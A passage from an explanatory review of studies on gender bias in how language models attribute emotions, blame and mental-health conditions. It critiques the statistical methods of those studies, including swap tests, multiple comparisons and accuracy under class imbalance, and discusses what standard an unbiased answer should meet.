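| People's self-reports | 0.98 (US) | 0.41 (South Korea) | 0.47 (Japan) | 0.65 (Hong Kong) |

The three American models rated women as clearly more emotional in every language, while the three Asian models mostly showed little difference. All 16 items in the scale leaned towards women for Claude in Korean, so its 2.04 is not due to a few odd questions. Four parts of the scale, including fearfulness, each had a d of about 1 or more.

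Choi and colleagues point out that 2.04 is five times the Korean figure for people. They warn that the two numbers measure different things, but the comparison is still misleading. The standard deviation in the bottom row measures how much Korean women and men vary, while in Claude's row it measures how much Claude's answers vary when it answers the same question again. As with human raters who agree closely, d can be large even when the answers for women and men differ little. The comparison between models has the same weakness, though this alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 0.06 against 1.76.

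The researchers also treat the fact that the candidate was hired as the kind of personal information that usually weakens stereotypes. But it is a weak clue here, because being hired suggests that someone is competent and is little evidence of whether they cry easily.

Companies have since replaced all three American models, and there is little reason to expect the newer ones to behave alike. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026) tested ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5. The researchers gave each model sentences written as if by a child, about things like a favourite doll or a Superman figure, and asked it to imagine the writer. Two models attributed boyish sentences to girls more readily than girlish sentences to boys, three did the opposite, and five treated the two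 cases alike.

A model can treat both kinds of sentence alike and still follow stereotypes. GPT-5.5 was among the five even-handed models, but it gave the expected gender about nine times in ten for each kind. Bolzoni and Capraro's test measures whether a model departs from one stereotype more than the other, so a model that consistently follows both passes. None of the sentences tested emotion directly, although some concerned personality, such as being caring or tough. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025), which changes the gender in a fixed caption, likewise finds bias in some models and not in others.

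### Which predictions from psychology hold?

The models reproduce people's beliefs best for sadness and anger, as one would expect, since those beliefs are strong. For fear, the persona experiment found only a small gender gap, mostly due to one family of models, which fits the conflicting evidence from text. But Claude and GPT scored high on a scale that includes fearfulness, which suggests that the result depends on the question asked. A model asked to name one main emotion may name fear for anyone facing a threat, and still rate women as more fearful in general.

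The evidence that people assign pride to men is weaker than the evidence for anger, but pride had a larger ratio than anger in the persona experiment. Pride is not one of ISEAR's seven emotions, so every time a model answered "pride" it was relabeling another emotion, most likely joy. The models answered "pride" about 1,900 more times as men than as women, and "joy" about 2,100 more times as women than as men. They seem to have often labeled the same success pride for a man and joy for a woman. Since people feel pride in what they caused themselves, the models may be giving men more credit for successes.

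People also associate guilt and shame more with women, but the models did not consistently do so. In the 2024 experiment, four of the five models chose shame more often when answering as men, three chose guilt more often as men, and the totals for women and men were nearly equal. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues write that the direction of the gender difference is the same in every model, but this is not true of guilt and shame. Kamruzzaman and colleagues also found more shame for men and describe their results as matching the stereotype, although in psychologists' research the stereotype links shame with women.

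Persona experiments can't test whether models treat women as more emotional in general. Each answer names one emotion, so more sadness for women means less of some other emotion. Studies of emotion words in stories and ratings of Emotionality don't have this limit, and most of the models in them attribute more emotion to women, with clear exceptions.

These experiments don't test whether the gap depends on the setting or on status at work, as it does in people's stereotypes. The published counts combine quarrels, bereavements and exam results, though researchers could separate them. No one has specified the personas' jobs.

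The persona prompts are about what a person would feel, so they don't test for display rules, the norms about which emotions people should show. Some of the models' explanations contain such rules anyway. When asked why a man might feel guilty about a childhood sin, the smallest Llama 2 model answered that he had shown feelings that weren't "manly". When asked how a man would react to an insult from another man, the middle-sized model answered that he would be angry but might try to hide it.

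## Do models read the same description differently when the gender changes?

When only the gender in a description changes, language models seem to name mostly the same emotions. A test on image captions found no reliable difference for anger, fear or sadness, but it was too weak statistically to rule out a modest one. In a larger study of blame, changing the gender changed some verdicts, usually in women's favour. Programs that detect emotion also make more mistakes with men's writing, which can't be found by changing the gender in a description.

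### How a swap test works

A swap test gives a model the same text twice and changes only the words that show gender, such as "she" and "he". The model answers questions about someone else, like an onlooker who hears about an argument between friends. The persona experiment by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also changed only the gender, but it told models to answer as a man or a woman.

A careless swap can change more than gender. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how language models rank emergency patients by urgency, changes the patient's gender and first name together, and then each one alone, to find out which affects the ranking. It leaves out conditions such as pregnancy, where a swap would make no sense. Stories about feelings have a similar problem, because changing a wife into a man also makes the couple same-sex.

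### Do models see different emotions in a man and a woman?

In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues took 1,000 computer-written captions of photographs, which describe who the person is, what they are doing and where. They made three versions of each caption, one about a man, one about a woman and one about "this person". Six models, including GPT-5 mini, then picked from a list of 26 emotions the ones that the person was most likely feeling. A model could pick several. The list includes anger, fear and sadness but not pride.

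For each model and emotion, the researchers compared how often the model picked the emotion for men and for women. They report a p-value for each comparison, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if gender made no difference. One model never picked one of the emotions, which leaves 155 comparisons. Only four have a p-value below 0.05, those for confusion, pleasure, anticipation and sensitivity. For anger, fear and sadness, the smallest p-value in any model is 0.27.

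With 155 comparisons, about eight should have p-values below 0.05 by chance alone. Herbert and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a significant gender bias for at least one emotion, but their table shows this for three of the six. The standard is also too easy to meet, because a model with no bias would have a 74% chance of at least one significant result in 26 independent comparisons.

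### Does the test waste its own design?

The table doesn't show that the models are unbiased either, because the researchers compared totals and ignored which captions belonged together. Suppose a model gives these answers (the numbers are invented):

| | Picks anger for the woman | Doesn't pick anger for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Picks anger for the man | 78 captions | 22 captions |
| Doesn't pick anger for the man | 2 captions | 898 captions |

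The totals are 100 angry men and 80 angry women out of 1,000 each. A test that treats these as two unrelated groups gives a p-value of about 0.12, so a researcher would report no bias. McNemar's test uses only the 24 captions where the answer changed. If gender didn't matter, about half the changes should go each way, but 22 of them go the same way. That would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

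The test on totals is also less likely to give a false positive when the captions come in pairs, because chance makes the two totals differ less than those of unrelated groups. Four low p-values where one would expect eight are therefore unsurprising, and the test could have missed a modest bias. Anyone with the models' answers to each caption could settle this by rerunning the analysis with McNemar's test.

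Five of the six models picked more emotions in total for women, by 3% at most. This fits the belief that women are more emotional, but the list includes labels such as "engagement" that people wouldn't usually call emotional.

The gap in anger was much larger in the persona experiment, where the prompts pushed models to act out a gender and allowed only a one-word answer. The captions only mention a gender, and models could choose both anger and sadness.

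### Can developers remove the bias?

Herbert and colleagues tried four remedies on a small Mistral model, which had started with one p-value below 0.05.

| Remedy | What the researchers did | Emotions with a p-value below 0.05 (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 |
| Instruction | Told the model to disregard any gender bias | 1 |
| Examples | Showed it a tearful woman and a tearful man with the same emotions | 5 |
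| Step-by-step reasoning | Asked it to explain its choices before answering | 1 |
| Fine-tuning | Trained it further on 100 captions, each with a man and with a woman and with the same emotions for both | 0 |

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning works and that changes to the prompt do not. But going from one low p-value to none isn't evidence of improvement, because chance alone would produce about one. The only clear change came from the examples, which seem to have made the model more biased.

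Fine-tuning may also have made the model less useful. In the February 2026 workshop version of the paper, the fine-tuned models picked about 21 of the 26 emotions for every caption and never picked anger. A model that picks nearly every emotion for everyone has little room to treat women and men differently. In the other version, the model picked a more sensible six emotions per caption. Neither version shows whether fine-tuning made the answers less accurate, because the researchers did not compare the models' answers with the emotions that human annotators had chosen.

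They also trained one copy of the model only on captions about women and another only on captions about men, then gave both the neutral captions. The copies differed reliably on more than half of the emotions. The copy trained on captions about women picked suffering more often (79 times against 20) but, contrary to the stereotype, picked fear less often (23 times against 59). Each copy learned from just 200 captions, so some of these differences probably come from which photographs happened to be in each set. The researchers could have measured this by training two copies on different sets of captions about women.

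### Who gets the blame?

Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) used a matched design in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*. They took 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of the poster's and the other person's gender (man or woman). Four models then judged whether the poster was at fault. The researchers counted a change as favouring women if a model stopped blaming the poster when the poster became a woman, or started blaming the poster when the other person became a woman.

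| Model | Verdicts that changed with gender | Share of changes that favoured women |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (a 32B version) | 6.3% | 64% |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.2% | 73% |
| Qwen 32B | 19.1% | 64% |

Some of these changes have nothing to do with gender, because a model doesn't always give the same verdict twice. The researchers asked for five verdicts on each version of 150 posts, and 90% to 93% of GPT-5 mini's verdicts matched its most common one for that version. By a rough calculation, asking GPT-5 mini the same question again would change at least 10% of its verdicts, about as many as changing the gender did. Random changes should favour women and men equally often, so the evidence of bias is in the direction of the changes.

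The other person's gender affected the verdict more than the poster's did. Depending on the model, the odds that the poster was blamed were 9% to 52% lower when the poster was female, and 2.7 to 9.2 times as high when the other person was female. The overall effect was more modest, because most posts were so clear-cut that even a large change in the odds left the verdict the same. In total, changes favouring women outnumbered other changes by only 2 to 5 in every 100 comparisons.

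When the researchers left out romantic conflicts, the poster's odds of blame were still about two to four times higher in all four models if the other person was female, so turning couples into same-sex ones doesn't explain the whole effect.

The researchers also asked the models to rate the other person. The models rated a woman as more harmed or distressed, more vulnerable and less in control of the situation than a man in the same position. The differences were at most 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, but they went in the same direction in every model. The models did not rate how angry or sad anyone was, but people tend to associate low control with sadness and fear, so these ratings are the closest the study comes to the stereotype of women's emotions.

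GPT-5 mini showed no bias in the caption test but a consistent one here. The caption test may have been too weak to find a bias, or models may treat women and men more alike when naming feelings than when assigning blame.

### Do men's feelings go unnoticed?

A model could pass every swap test and still interpret one sex's writing less accurately, because women and men may write differently. Smirnov and colleagues found that programs make more mistakes with men's writing. They had reasons to expect either result, since training data often contain less about women, which usually makes programs worse for women, but men report more difficulty putting their feelings into words.

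A program's label counted as an error if it was positive and the post's author had tagged a negative mood, or the reverse. The error rate was reliably higher for men's posts in 115 of the 144 combinations of program and mood, and it was never reliably higher for women's. For privacy reasons the researchers did not send the posts to outside companies, so they did not test the strongest language models.

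The programs were not given the author's gender, so hiding it wouldn't help. Their errors may also come partly from the posts. If a man tags a post "lonely" but writes only about a football match, no reader could tell from the text that he was lonely.

The pattern may extend to video. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that models rated recorded actors' emotions as less intense than human raters did on average. This was true for both sexes, but the gap was larger for men.

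The gender a model answers as can also matter. Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write 20 scenarios for each of 135 emotion words without using the word itself. They then asked the largest Llama 3.1 model to name the emotion and began its answer with a phrase such as "As a woman, I think". The model was less accurate when answering as a woman than as a man, and as a woman it tended to mistake anger for fear.

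In a similar test of 28 women and 32 men, the women also mistook anger for fear more often than the men did, though with so few people the human results are uncertain. The researchers found that the model's accuracy matches that of real groups, but they list gender as an exception, so the female persona's lower score is probably not a fair picture of women.

### What would an unbiased answer be?

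Researchers need a standard for the right answer before they can call a model biased. Herbert and colleagues count a model as unbiased if it picks each emotion as often for men as for women. They argue that nobody knows the true rates and that equality is a clear reference point, but they accept that a difference could be justified if women and men express emotion differently.

The alternative is to use population rates. In the pandemic survey described earlier, 11% of women and 7% of men had high scores for negative emotion. Suppose distressed people are four times as likely as others to write a certain vague post. A model that used the survey's rates correctly would put the chance of distress at 33% if the author is a woman and 23% if the author is a man. If the post is much more specific, and distressed people are 100 times as likely as others to write it, the figures are 93% and 88%.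 Under this standard, a good model would treat the sexes somewhat differently when the post gives little evidence of distress or its absence, and more alike as the evidence gets stronger.

Estimates of population rates vary by source. The diary studies suggest that surveys relying on memory may reflect the stereotype. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, show how much the choice of source can matter, though for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) rather than an emotion. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of symptoms and had it match each to a woman's name, a man's name or an irrelevant word ("basketball"). For the type of ADHD that combines inattention and hyperactivity, 60.7% of the names it chose were women's.

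| Standard | Expected share of women | Verdict on GPT-4o's 60.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | About 11 points too many women |
| Adult patients at a group of Dutch clinics | 61.3% | Almost exactly right |
| Older estimates of two men for every woman | 33% | About 27 points too many women |

The wording of the test also changed the result. When choosing between the words "women" and "men", GPT-4o chose "women" 93% of the time. For inattentive symptoms, it chose "women" 80% of the time but women's names only 38% of the time. However, the prompts always put "women" before "men" and the man's name before the woman's, so the model may have favoured whichever came first.

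A third standard is the person's own report, which is the natural one if the goal is to know what somebody feels. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 Americans to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts. The researchers scored how well labels from language models and other people matched the writers' own, with 1 as a perfect match. Language models scored 0.40, people of the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and other people scored 0.28. Telling the models about the writer's background, including gender, improved their labels only slightly.

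Observers' emotion labels are also a poor substitute for people's own. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) found that models trained on observers' labels could not predict how agitated or calm people said they felt, and predicted only moderately well how pleasant people said the feeling was. The models predicted pleasantness much better when people were talking about something that mattered to them.

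People's own reports of their emotions can't serve as the standard in a swap test, because nobody can say what a man who described an argument would have felt as a woman. Expecting the same label for both versions is therefore a sensible default, especially with detailed descriptions, where even a model that used population rates would treat the sexes almost alike. People's own reports are the better standard for judging how well a model understands real people.

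### What does this mean for mental-health screening?

Differences in depression rates between women and men can mislead a program that screens for depression. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference*, trained models on recorded interviews in which 38% of the women and 24% of the men were depressed. They then tested the models on a group with almost equal rates, 29% and 30%. One model, which received the speaker's gender along with the voice, flagged women as depressed 2.6 times as often as men.

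To correct this, the researchers trained a second model to guess from gender alone, then subtracted its influence from the final answer. The corrected model was slightly more accurate overall, but it flagged men about 1.4 times as often as women, which suggests the correction went too far. Balancing the training data by discarding interviews brought the results for men and women close to equal but made the model less accurate. The test group had only 47 people, 14 of them depressed, so a few different answers could change any of these figures.

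*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) used transcripts from the same collection of interviews. After seeing one example, GPT-4o mini detected 81% of the depressed women and 74% of the depressed men. When the prompt listed signs of depression and told the model to treat everyone equally and avoid stereotypes, the gap was not statistically significant. But there were only 19 depressed men, so a seven-point gap amounts to one or two men. The study is therefore weak evidence both that models miss depression more often in men and that the instruction helps.

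A larger study, *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026), seems to point the other way. It compared five models' judgements of 555 interviews against diagnoses from structured clinical interviews. All five were more accurate about depression in men than in women. GPT-5 Mini, for example, was right about 87% of the men and 82% of the women.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because only 15% of the participants were depressed. A program that always answered "no" would be right 85% of the time while missing every depressed participant, and the best of the five models reached only 86%. If depression was less common among the men than the women, as is usual, a model that tends to answer "no" would look more accurate for men even if it missed the same share of depressed people in both groups. It is more useful to compare the share of depressed men and of depressed women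 that a model finds.

The study also suggests how models could miss people who hide distress. When GPT-4.1 Mini failed to detect anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, its explanation often mentioned the symptoms but added that the person was coping or had support. If men are more likely to say they are managing, a model that gives weight to such remarks will miss more men with these disorders.

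Developers of a screening tool therefore need to run a swap test and also measure missed cases separately for women and men. Improving one result can worsen the other. If a tool misses more depressed men because men reveal less in what they write, its developers could refer men at a lower score than women. The tool would then miss fewer men, but it would fail the swap test because a man and a woman who wrote the same words could get different answers.
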